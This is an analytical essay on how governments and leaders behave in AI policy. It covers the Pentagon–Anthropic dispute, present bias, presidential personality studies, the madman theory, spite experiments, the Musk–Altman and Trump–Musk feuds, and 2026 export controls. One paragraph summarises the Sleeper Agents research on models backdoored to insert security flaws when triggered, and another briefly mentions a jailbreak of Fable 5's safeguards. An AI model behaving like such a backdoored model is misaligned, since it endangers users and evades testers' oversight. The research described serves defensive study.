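The Pentagon's final argument against Anthropic had a similar weakness. As Lin pointed out, if the company might secretly alter Claude whatever its contract said, accepting the clause would not have reduced that risk. An Anthropic employee who fully believed Amodei's memo could make the same mistake about the administration by treating any later offer from it as a trick.

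### What verification can and cannot replace

Governments can avoid some of these arguments by checking what another government does instead of judging whether it is sincere. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, at a location that a 1972 treaty on missile defense did not allow. Moscow said the radar was for tracking spacecraft. American officials could see where the radar stood and which way it faced, so they did not have to work out whether Soviet leaders meant what they said. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

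Few treaty violations are as visible as a radar. Diplomats spent more than six years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but in 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that it would miss cheaters and expose commercial and defense secrets. Under an AI treaty, large data centers would be about as hard to hide as a radar, but checking whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers would be more like checking whether a fermenter is making vaccines or weapons.

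In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, each side had to trust the other where it could not check. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it had to rely on the Pentagon's promise to observe the company's two limits. The Pentagon could test each new model before installing it, which removed much of the need to trust Anthropic, but tests can miss behavior that appears only under special conditions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. A tester who never mentioned 2024 could have approved such a model. The experiment shows that the kind of tampering the Pentagon feared is possible, but not that Anthropic was likely to attempt it.

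Verification is also of little use against a leader who does not care about getting caught, and it cannot show what a government will do later. In December 2002 North Korea ordered international inspectors to leave its nuclear sites, and the next month it announced that it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Until they left, the inspectors could report what was happening at those sites, but not how long the government would let them stay. A country that pauses its AI work under a treaty will have to judge how long its rival's leaders will let inspectors stay. A mistake would be tolerable if the country would have time to catch up after the inspectors leave.

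## Impulsiveness: sudden decisions and reversals

A leader who signed an AI treaty in good faith may still expel the inspectors after one bad week. Impulsiveness means acting without deliberation or foresight, and it is easy to confuse with speed. A president who orders an evacuation minutes after an attack is not impulsive if officials planned it years before. A reversal is not impulsive either if it follows news that would have changed a careful person's mind. Mythos, for example, seems to have changed the Trump administration's view of oversight. Some leaders also fake a short temper to frighten opponents, which takes planning.

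A leader can act on impulse even after a long policy process. Officials can spend months on a policy that their leader then drops after one phone call, without using anything the officials learned.

### A policy that looks better from a distance

Economists call one kind of impulsiveness present bias. A present-biased leader gives full weight to what happens now and multiplies everything later by a fraction *β*:

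value of a policy = effects now + *β* × effects later

Suppose an order on AI safety will bring complaints from industry, worth −6, in the week of the signing, and will prevent damage worth 10 a year later. The leader's *β* is 0.5. A month before the signing, both effects are in the future, so the order is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2, and the leader tells the staff to go ahead. On the day of the signing, the complaints are immediate but the damage is still a year away. The order is now worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1, so the leader cancels it. The leader may then sincerely ask for a new version next month.

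A steadily short-sighted leader, who halves the value of anything for each year of delay, also values the order at −1 on the day of the signing. A month earlier the value is about −0.94, still negative, so this leader would have stopped the draft at the start. Present bias instead predicts support that collapses near the deadline.

The staff could rescue the order by reducing the complaints from 6 to 4, since −4 + 5 = 1. They could also delay its start until some months after the signing, so that most of the complaints come later too, although the leader could still revoke the order in the meantime.

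However, a last-minute reversal does not prove present bias. A perfectly patient leader would also cancel if the staff had predicted complaints worth 6 and the leader learned that morning that they would be worth 12.

### Scoring presidents' personalities

Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits, the "Big Five": neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. To rate past presidents on these traits, the psychologists Steven Rubenzer and Thomas Faschingbauer asked more than 100 biographers and other experts to fill in a questionnaire on the presidents' behalf. The ratings cover presidents up to George W. Bush.

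Gallagher and Allen (2014), in *Presidential Personality*, compared presidents' Big Five scores with their foreign-policy decisions. Presidents who scored high on excitement seeking, a part of extraversion, were more likely to use force. Those who scored high on openness to action, a liking for new activities, made more variable decisions. The second finding matters more for forecasting. Two presidents could use force equally often, one only when circumstances strongly favored it and the other in many unlikely cases as well. A model of interests and circumstances would predict the first president's decisions much better.

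Neither trait is quite the same as impulsiveness. The standard Big Five questionnaire has separate scales for impulsiveness, which mostly concerns resisting cravings, and for deliberation, the habit of thinking before acting. A low deliberation score would be closer to what critics of rational-actor models mean by impulsiveness.

The sample is also small, because even a study of hundreds of crises involves at most a few dozen presidents, who governed in very different times. The experts knew what each president had done, and may have rated some as thrill-seekers because of their wars.

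Other results are mixed. In the doctoral dissertation *Who Ups the Ante?*, Gallagher found that leaders' general appetite for risk affected their use of force, but results for particular traits were less consistent. *American presidents, their personal and psychological characteristics*, a thesis from Iowa State University, found little connection between such traits and military force, and warned that there are too few presidents to be sure. In *Taking Matters into Their Own Hands*, Gallagher and Blackstone (2015) found that both personality and institutions affect how many executive orders a president issues. The study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Hail to the Narcissist* linked grandiose narcissism both to skill in handling crises and setting the agenda and to unethical conduct.

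This research makes it plausible that some presidents are harder to predict than others, but it does not show how likely a particular president is to abandon a particular agreement.

### The madman theory

Richard Nixon wanted other governments to think he was impulsive. According to his aide H. R. Haldeman, Nixon hoped North Vietnam would believe that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and would beg for peace. He called this the madman theory.

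In October 1969 Nixon tried something similar on the Soviet Union. American forces around the world raised their readiness from October 13, and on October 27 the Air Force began sending 18 B-52 bombers with nuclear weapons over Alaska and the Arctic towards Soviet territory. Nixon hoped the alert would frighten Soviet leaders into pressing North Vietnam to compromise. He kept it secret from the American public and did not tell the commanders who carried it out why he had ordered it.

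The alert produced no visible concession, and American troops fought in Vietnam for three more years. Soviet leaders, then in a border conflict with China, had no clear way to tell what the signal meant. The alert was also dangerous, because some bombers circled unsafely close to other aircraft. Nixon and his staff planned the alert as a performance, so it was not impulsive.

The strategist Daniel Ellsberg had explained in 1959 how such a performance might work. According to McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, he meant this as a warning about America's opponents, not as advice. Suppose a leader demands a concession and threatens war if the other side refuses. The other side would lose 5 by conceding and 1,000 in a war. If it sees even a 1% chance that the leader will fight, its expected loss from resisting is 10, which is more than 5, so it gives in.

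That calculation assumes that giving in prevents an attack. If the leader is erratic enough to have a 0.8% chance of attacking anyway, the expected loss from giving in is 5 + 8 = 13, compared with 10 from resisting, so resisting is better. This is a version of Fearon's commitment problem, because a reputation for madness that makes a leader's threats more believable also makes promises of peace less believable.

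McManus therefore separates kinds of apparent madness, with one leader to illustrate each:

| How opponents see the leader | On certain issues | On everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Calculates, but with extreme preferences** | Adolf Hitler in the Sudetenland crisis | Saddam Hussein |
| **Does not weigh consequences** | Nikita Khrushchev in the Berlin crisis | Muammar Qaddafi |

McManus expects extreme preferences on a single issue to help a leader most, because opponents can believe that the leader will stop once satisfied. Britain and France wrongly believed this of Hitler in 1938. Opponents would put an impulsive leader in the bottom row, where the reputation is less useful.

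In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2019) measured leaders' reputations for madness from news reports and compared them with records of military disputes. After finding a coding error, McManus published a correction in 2020 with new results covering 759 disputes and 62,384 observations, each of a pair of leaders in one year.

Leaders with a strong reputation for madness were much more likely to become targets in disputes. The average pair of leaders in the data had a 0.7% chance of a dispute in a given year, and the corrected estimate implies that this rises to about 6% if the potential target has such a reputation. When a leader with this reputation started a dispute, the other side was more likely to respond with force or threats of its own, with a 42% chance rising to about 59%. A slight reputation for madness did help in disputes, but only for leaders with less than about 40% of the pair's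 combined military power.

The first of these findings holds in nearly every alternative test in the correction, although Saddam appears in 12 of the 20 observations that influence it most. The second is more fragile. Only about 14 of the 759 disputes began with a leader who had a strong reputation for madness, and the effect disappears when reputations are averaged over five years. Journalists may also call leaders mad because those leaders are already in conflict with the journalists' own countries. McManus used the previous year's reputation and allowed for recent disputes, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

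According to these results, a leader of the world's most powerful country would gain little from seeming mad. In LSE's *Trump's foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a Madman advantage*, McManus adds that true madness would probably lead to strategic errors, and that it was unclear whether Trump's volatility was genuine or an act. An erratic leader could also weaken deterrence schemes such as MAIM, because a country has less reason to halt its AI project as demanded if it expects its rival to attack anyway.

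### The order Trump called off

On May 21, 2026, Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity about three hours before the ceremony. Some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Twelve days later he signed nearly the same text.

Officials had spent weeks on the order, or months according to one quoted in The Daily Beast. They were responding to the danger that models like Mythos could help hackers. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that new models should be released only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Nusca, 2026, *Trump's AI policies sound oh so familiar*).

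The draft was much milder than that. Developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, and a clause ruled out mandatory licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, describe the draft as about as modest as a federal intervention could be, though they accept that a 90-day delay would hurt a company in a race.

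Sacks had left his White House post but still advised the president. Early that week three officials briefed him on the draft. He told them he could accept it but wanted a shorter window, according to Mint, which retold a *Washington Post* report. On Wednesday night he began to object. On Thursday morning he called Trump without telling the officials or even his own staff, as Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) reported in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*.

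Sacks argued that the companies were already cooperating and that reviews would slow them down against China. He also feared that companies would come to treat a voluntary review as compulsory, and that a later administration might abuse it. Officials replied that the order would not bind a later administration. That answers the legal point, but in practice a new president would still inherit the testing procedures and the staff who run them. Some officials also thought that skipping reviews would help China, which could use newly released models to attack American systems.

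It is less clear who else influenced the decision. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Musk and Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk called a similar report false and said that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reported that Meta said the same about Zuckerberg. Four people told Cai and colleagues that Trump delayed the signing partly because several chief executives could not come to the ceremony at short notice.

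Trump said he disliked "certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. He did not say what he wanted to change, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). In an interview the next morning, he said he had heard other people's concerns but had also seen problems himself (Burns, Miller and Haslett, *Trump had 'many' concerns about AI draft policy order*).

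Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then revived the order with Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration it could not put off an order forever. On Monday, June 1, senior officials met at the White House, with Sacks on the phone, and Trump approved the order that night.

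The version he signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), allows the government up to 30 days of access. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the only other notable change was that officials would consult the Commerce secretary instead of going straight to an agency within the department.

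### Impulse, lobbying or a dislike of regulation?

The timing looks impulsive because Trump surprised officials who had worked on the order for weeks and gave only vague reasons. If he had found serious faults in the draft, the June version would probably differ more. Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing before he signed the order, complained that AI policy depended on whoever had talked to the president last.

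But postponing a signature is often cautious, and nothing in the order had to happen that day. Sacks may also have raised objections that the staff had not presented to Trump, in which case Trump was responding to new information, even if the drafters had heard it before. His support collapsed near the deadline, as present bias predicts, but it would also have collapsed then if he had not paid attention to the text until that morning.

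Lobbying explains the change in the text better. Industry officials had asked for the 90-day window to be cut to 14 days, and they got 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a source who credits Sacks with the shorter window and with keeping the framework voluntary. The source also says that Sacks and another official pushed for the clause against licensing. But the framework was already voluntary in the May draft, and Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) shows that the draft already contained the clause. The cancellation therefore did not produce either of those points, though Sacks may have won them earlier.

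Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works at the lobbying firm BGR, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war". The industry was also divided, since OpenAI had supported the outlines of the order before Trump cancelled it. A company could already offer the government less than 90 days' access, or none, so the shorter limit may change little in practice.

Trump's consistent dislike of regulation explains why Sacks's call worked. One of Axios' sources said that Trump "just hates regulation", and he had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office. Given this, the cancellation is less surprising than how far the draft got. His dislike of regulation does not by itself explain the signature in June, but WIRED's sources say he came to think that enough of the industry supported a 30-day window. This suggests that he objected more to burdens on companies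 than to oversight itself.

The explanations make different predictions about the next order on AI:

| If the main cause was | The next order |
|---|---|
| Impulse | could collapse or change close to the signing, whatever it contains |
| Lobbying | will lose the clauses that well-connected companies oppose, and pass if they agree on it |
| A preference for speed | will stall or shrink if it delays new models, even if nobody calls the president |

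The nearest later example is the White House Accord of September, though it is not an executive order. Both lobbying and a preference for speed could explain a voluntary pledge that Zuckerberg drafted, so the accord does not help us choose between them. A better test would be a policy that large companies wanted even though it slowed new models, such as a licensing scheme that kept out smaller competitors. Lobbying would be the better explanation if Trump signed it, and a preference for speed would be if he refused.

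Trump's dislike of regulation best explains the general direction of the May and June episode, and lobbying explains the number of days in the window. Impulse, at most, explains the date. An analyst who knew the interests involved could have predicted in early May that Trump would sign a voluntary order with a shorter window, and would have been right about everything except May 21. The episode therefore departed only slightly from a rational-actor forecast. The twelve-day delay did some harm, because Bessent was waiting for the order before exploring a similar framework with China, and it could have mattered much more if hackers had been using a new model to attack banks at the time.

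### Slowing decisions down

Frazier and Rozenshtein call for a process that can settle such disagreements through deliberation. They also want Congress to provide stability while presidential policy can change with a phone call. More consultation probably would not have saved the May order, however, because its drafters had already consulted widely, including with Sacks. Since 1962, a standing order has required draft executive orders to go through the budget office and the Justice Department, but a president can refuse to sign one without consulting anyone.

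Staff could instead collect objections in writing and show them to the president before sending invitations. A last-minute caller would then have fewer new objections to raise. Staff might also learn early that the president disliked the whole idea. The procedure would help less if the president did not read the objections or gave more weight to a friend's advice than to a memo.

A compulsory delay is stronger, but it also does more harm. Suppose a government makes 20 major decisions in a year. Four are rash, and a week's delay would prevent each of them, avoiding 10 units of harm each time. Two are emergencies, and a week's delay would cause 30 units of harm in each. Even if delaying the other 14 did no harm, a rule that delayed every decision by a week would prevent 40 units of harm and cause 60, so the government is better off without it.

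An exemption for emergencies can reverse this result. If the leader uses it for the two emergencies and two of the four rash decisions, the delay saves 20 on the other two rash decisions and does no harm in the emergencies. American agencies, though not the president, already work under such a rule. They normally have to publish a proposed regulation and invite comments, but may skip this step for "good cause".

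Delay can cause other problems. If a government announced export controls a month ahead, foreign buyers could stockpile chips before the controls took effect. After a cyberattack that used a new AI model, a week might be enough for other hackers to copy the method. Such cases make an exemption necessary, but a leader who can invoke it alone can call any sudden decision urgent. Requiring a second official to agree would help only if that official could refuse without being fired.

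## Personal rivalry, spite and status

A week's delay may stop a leader from acting in anger, but it will do little to weaken a grudge that has lasted for years. Several people who make decisions about AI once worked together and then fell out, and some of their disputes have gone to court. An analyst who notices such a feud still has to work out what each side wants from it.

Someone who wants to win cares about the contract, the market or the office. Someone who wants a particular person to lose will keep fighting when there is nothing left to win, and may be content if a third party wins instead. Someone who wants recognition cares whether others acknowledge their rank or contribution.

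Suppose a founder is suing a former partner, who offers a choice of settlements: a large payment with no admission of fault, the partner's resignation with no payment, or a public statement that the founder deserves the credit for the company. The founder's choice would reveal a lot about the motive. In practice, few opponents make such offers, and most acts serve several motives at once. A company benefits when a competitor's chief executive resigns in disgrace, even if no one there hated the executive. Someone who wants to be the most admired person in a field also gains standing when a rival loses it, so a wish for status can look like spite.

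### Experiments on destroying other people's money

Economists have tried to separate these motives through experiments in which people gain nothing by harming others. In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2008), 40 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands earned about a euro for each magazine advertisement they rated. After each round, they could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings, at no cost or gain to themselves. Pairs stayed together for eight or ten rounds.

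In one version, players could see exactly how much their partner had destroyed, and students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions. In the other, each player also randomly lost up to €1.60, so victims usually could not tell whether their partner or chance was to blame. Students destroyed money in 39.4% of decisions in that version. Because these figures are shares of decisions rather than people, a few persistent students could account for much of the destruction.

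Abbink and Sadrieh think that fear of retaliation explains the difference. Destruction rose sharply in the last round of both versions, when the victim could no longer retaliate. Students who earned little were no more destructive than others, which counts against envy as the motive. But some students may have attacked because they expected their partner to attack them. The sample was also small.

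An experiment in which destruction is free cannot show that people will pay to hurt someone. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001), participants had to give up some of their own cash to "burn" other people's, and a majority still did. When the price rose, burning usually fell by a smaller percentage. If a 10% price increase reduces burning by 5%, for example, total spending on burning rises by about 4.5%. However, the experiment gave some participants arbitrary gifts, and the others were especially keen to burn that money. Much of the apparent spite may have been resentment of an unfair advantage.

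*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants. On average, people reduced someone else's income in about 30% of the decisions where they could, with no prospect of financial gain. The figure was highest, at 60%, in vendetta games, though only three studies, with 870 participants, used them. In these games, two players take turns and can pay to take some of the other's money or chance of winning a lottery. Players who cared only about money and thought ahead would not retaliate, but many participants did.

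In another group of experiments, people first played a cooperation game and could then punish each other and take revenge for punishments. They did so in only 14% of decisions. The rate therefore depends heavily on the setting, and no single percentage describes how spiteful people are. In games where people simply destroy money, Karakostas and colleagues also found less destruction when it was costly and more when the victim belonged to another group.

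### What does not carry over to governments

The sums in these experiments were small, and a student who destroys a few euros of a stranger's money risks almost nothing, whereas a president who ruins a company may lose votes, tax revenue or a supplier that the armed forces need. These differences suggest that the experiments overstate how often governments act out of spite.

Other differences suggest the opposite. The students were anonymous, so they had no past insults to avenge. Officials can also spend public money on a feud, while the students in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment had to spend their own. Officials can hide spite more easily too. An official who delays a rival's license can usually blame a backlog. By contrast, if a student in the hidden version destroyed the full 80 cents, there was a 47% chance that the total loss would exceed €1.60 and reveal what the student had done.

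These experiments show that many ordinary people will sometimes harm others for no material gain, especially when they can hide it. An analyst cannot use the results to estimate how often a president or a chief executive would do the same.

In an experiment on status, *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, Renshon recruited political and military leaders from an executive program at Harvard, along with a comparison group of similar age and background. Participants made decisions with real money at stake in a task about war and peace. Those who feared losing status were more likely to keep investing in a failing course of action, though power reduced this effect. This is somewhat reassuring about leaders who feel secure, but a president who sees his power slipping may behave more like the comparison group.

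### Leaders who care how they look

Governments often say that they must fight to preserve a reputation for resolve. This can be rational, since an opponent who expects resistance may not attack. In *Who Fights for Reputation* (2018), Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that some leaders also want to look resolute for its own sake. She links this to a trait called self-monitoring. High self-monitors watch how others react to them and adjust their behavior to make a better impression, while low self-monitors care more about being consistent and authentic. Colgan, Martínez Machain and colleagues (2019) debate the book in *Roundtable XI-10*.

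Yarhi-Milo asked 68 presidential historians to answer standard personality-test questions for the presidents, whom she could not test herself. She told the historians to think of each man as he was before his first election, so that wars would not affect their answers. Kennedy, Johnson, Reagan and Clinton scored as high self-monitors, and Ford, Carter and George H. W. Bush as low ones. The other four presidents from Truman to George W. Bush did not fit clearly into either group.

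After allowing for domestic and international conditions, Yarhi-Milo found that high self-monitors both started and took part in nearly twice as many militarized disputes as low self-monitors. In survey experiments she ran with Joshua Kertzer in the United States and Israel, high self-monitors who generally doubted that force works became more willing to fight when reputation was at stake. Self-monitoring made little difference among hawks.

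The comparison covers only seven presidents, and hindsight may have affected the historians' ratings, as with the Big Five scores. Kenneth Schultz, one of the reviewers, objected more broadly that scholars can now attribute Johnson's escalation in Vietnam to his Southern upbringing, his beliefs about foreign threats, his limited experience of combat or his self-monitoring, but nobody has shown which of these matters most. Another reviewer, Rachel Whitlark, thought that changing national interests explained Carter's response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan without reference to his personality.

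Whitlark also pointed out that leaders may want to be known for things other than resolve. Trump's meetings with the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un suggested to her that both men wanted to look clever and important. A leader like that might sign an AI treaty to be remembered for achieving it, but the same wish could make him refuse one that a predecessor had negotiated.

### Musk and Altman

The feud between Elon Musk and Sam Altman is unusually well documented because a lawsuit made many of their private messages public. They founded OpenAI with several others in 2015 as a nonprofit, and Musk gave it $38 million. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published while defending itself, Musk questioned the nonprofit structure even before the launch and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it. OpenAI chose which of his emails to publish.

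By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise billions of dollars for computing. According to OpenAI, Musk then demanded a majority of the shares, full control and the post of chief executive. Two other founders objected, warning him in an email quoted by ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Commercial interest explains the demand for shares better than the demand for control, since a minority owner would also have become very rich. Musk may have thought that he was the safest person to be in charge, or he may have wanted the position for its own sake, and neither motive requires any dislike of Altman.

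Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018, after telling the others that OpenAI would certainly fail unless it merged with Tesla, his car company. The merger would have benefited Tesla, so his motive here too looks commercial. In 2023 he started a competitor, xAI, and in 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, accusing them of breaking a promise to keep OpenAI a charity.

A competitor with purely commercial motives might also have sued. OpenAI is now valued at $852 billion. If a lawsuit had a 2% chance of reducing that value by a tenth, and xAI gained 5% of what OpenAI lost, the suit would be worth about $85 million to xAI, enough to cover substantial legal fees. eWeek reported that in February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI, which rejected the bid. Even a failed bid had a business purpose, because it put pressure on OpenAI to pay its nonprofit parent more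 when it restructured.

Musk said he was acting on principle, and the courts took the claim seriously. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring but called whether a charitable trust existed "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She also noted evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. In January 2026 she sent his claims of fraud and breach of charitable trust to trial, as MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026) reported. Brockman's private journals helped Musk's case because he had called the nonprofit mission "a lie" in them, according to The Next Web.

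Both men showed some personal hostility. In February, Altman wrote that he was "really excited to get Elon under oath" and called it "Christmas in April" (Gairola, 2026, *The Idea Of Elon Musk 'Under Oath' Excites Sam Altman*). Two days before the trial, Musk contacted Brockman about a settlement. When Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims, Musk allegedly replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America", according to an OpenAI court filing described in *Musk sought settlement with OpenAI before Oakland trial, filing shows* (Reuters, 2026). The judge did not allow the jury to see it.

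Musk sent the message, which sounds spiteful, while exploring a settlement. Someone who only wanted to see Altman ruined had little reason to explore one. A plaintiff who wanted money or concessions would also have refused to drop the case for nothing, and might have threatened embarrassment to get a better offer. If Musk had turned down terms that served his companies well, that would be better evidence of spite, but no such offer is publicly known.

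At the trial Musk sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal from OpenAI's leadership. On May 18, 2026, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk answered that the court had ruled on a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. Both statements are partly right, since Musk owns a competitor and the verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

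Altman's testimony suggests that he also wanted recognition. SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that he called it "extremely painful" that someone he had respected so much would not acknowledge what OpenAI had done and kept attacking it in public. Altman had reasons to appear hurt in front of a jury, but a purely commercial dispute would have given him less cause to feel hurt.

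In June a San Francisco judge dismissed xAI's separate claim that OpenAI had induced an engineer to steal its trade secrets, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, had also sued Apple and OpenAI over the use of ChatGPT on iPhones. In September it settled with Apple but continued against OpenAI, as Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* reported. A grudge against Altman would explain that choice, but a business without one might have done the same, because Apple controls access to hundreds of millions of iPhone users and OpenAI competes with SpaceXAI for them.

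Commercial interest can therefore explain nearly everything Musk did after 2018. Hostility probably made the fight nastier and may have prolonged it, but the record contains no decision that clearly cost Musk's companies more than it could have gained them. An analyst who ignored the feud and treated the two men as competitors would have made few serious mistakes about their conduct.

### Trump and Musk

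The same approach would have failed in June 2025. Musk had spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump and had just finished running the administration's efficiency drive. SpaceX depended on government contracts, and NASA depended on SpaceX's Dragon capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Both men had strong reasons to stay on good terms.

On June 3 Musk called Trump's main tax and spending bill a "disgusting abomination". Two days later Trump suggested canceling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk said SpaceX would begin to retire its Dragon spacecraft, but withdrew the threat the same day. He also claimed that Trump would have lost the election without him and complained of "such ingratitude". Tesla's shares fell 14% that day, cutting its market value by about $150 billion.

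Self-interest explains part of the quarrel. The bill ended a tax credit for buyers of electric cars, and Trump said this was why Musk was angry. Musk said he objected to the growing national debt. But he could have lobbied against the bill without insulting the president, and his complaint about ingratitude was a demand for recognition. His threat to retire the Dragon spacecraft didn't serve SpaceX either, because the company earned money from flying it.

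Shared interests then limited the damage. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were essential to the government. Musk said within a week that some of his posts had gone too far, although in July he announced a new political party. By September he and Trump were talking in public at a memorial service for the activist Charlie Kirk. CBS News reported that in May 2026 Musk missed the end of his trial against OpenAI to join Trump's delegation to a summit with Xi.

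An analyst who considered only the two men's interests would have been wrong about June 2025 but right about May 2026. The quarrel made them enemies for only a few months, so it would have been a mistake to conclude from it that the break was permanent.

### The dinner of September 2026

Trump had also quarreled with Dario Amodei, who in a leaked memo had accused the administration of wanting "dictator-style praise". On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown in AI development. Trump rejected the idea in a series of posts and named Amodei in one of them. On September 25 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. Two days later Trump had dinner with Amodei at the White House, as CBS News also confirmed in *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

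Trump and Amodei were meeting one-on-one for the first time, according to *Let's go and let's win* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei's opponents had sent the White House a document describing him as having "a long record of attacking Trump" and "deep Democratic ties". Whoever wrote it presumably thought Trump's opinion of Amodei could still change. Trump said before the meeting that they would discuss the slowdown, but that he favored going ahead and winning.

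The dinner is weaker evidence of a reconciliation than Trump's renewed alliance with Musk. Trump may never have disliked Amodei as much as some Pentagon officials did. He may have found it easier to be generous after a victory in court, or wanted to hear from the head of a company whose models had worried his advisers. The Pentagon's exclusion also stayed in force. But an analyst who assumed from the insults on both sides that the enmity was fixed would not have expected the dinner, or expected Amodei to sign the White House Accord two days later.

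### How long a grudge lasts

In race models such as the one by Armstrong and colleagues, each team's level of enmity is constant. These cases suggest that an analyst also needs to estimate how quickly enmity fades. The spiteful actor in the earlier example refused a profitable deal when *s*, the weight on the rival's loss, was above about 0.55. If a quarrel raised a leader's *s* to 1.2 and it then halved every two months, the leader would refuse the deal at first but accept it about ten weeks later. If *s* halved only every five years, the leader would keep refusing for nearly six years.

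Musk's quarrel with Trump looks more like the first case and his quarrel with Altman more like the second. One difference is that Musk and Trump each had something the other needed, while Musk and Altman were competing for the same customers. Two cases are far too few to show that this difference predicts which feuds will last, and a new insult can restart a feud that had nearly ended.

Short-lived enmity is a strong reason to put a notice period in an AI treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. In that time, the *s* of the leader whose spite halves every two months would fall from 1.2 to about 0.42, low enough to accept the deal again. A notice period is less useful against a lasting grudge or a government that ignores the requirement. In 2003 North Korea claimed that its withdrawal would take effect after one day, because it had already given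 most of its notice ten years earlier.

Renshon's experiment suggests that a leader who has announced a withdrawal in public may also go through with it after the anger has passed, for fear of looking weak and losing status. Negotiators could reduce this risk by keeping withdrawal notices confidential for the first few weeks, so that a leader could cancel one without anybody knowing.

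## One decision tested against every model: the June 2026 export controls

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its two newest AI models off the market, then let them return less than three weeks later. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and some observers suspected that officials were punishing the company again. The officials said they were dealing with a dangerous product. A security threat, agency routine, a leader's circle, ideology, bad faith, impulse and enmity can each explain the decision, so the episode is a good test of which explanations the evidence can rule out.

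### From release to withdrawal

On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organizations, which used it to find and repair software flaws. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards against hacking, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). American and British government testers had examined Fable 5 beforehand. A person close to Anthropic said the US government had approved the release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

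On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that this happened almost by accident, after Jassy mentioned the flaw on a call with White House officials about something else and they sent him to Bessent. He also told Bessent that other companies' models worried him. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to want a ban.

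Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others met on Friday morning, June 12. They asked for Amodei at about noon and reached him by phone within 75 minutes, according to a person close to Anthropic quoted in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Amodei had three calls with about half a dozen officials, and the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models.

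At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreigner could use either model, including foreigners who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Trump had personally authorized the restriction, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Quartz (2026) summarized.

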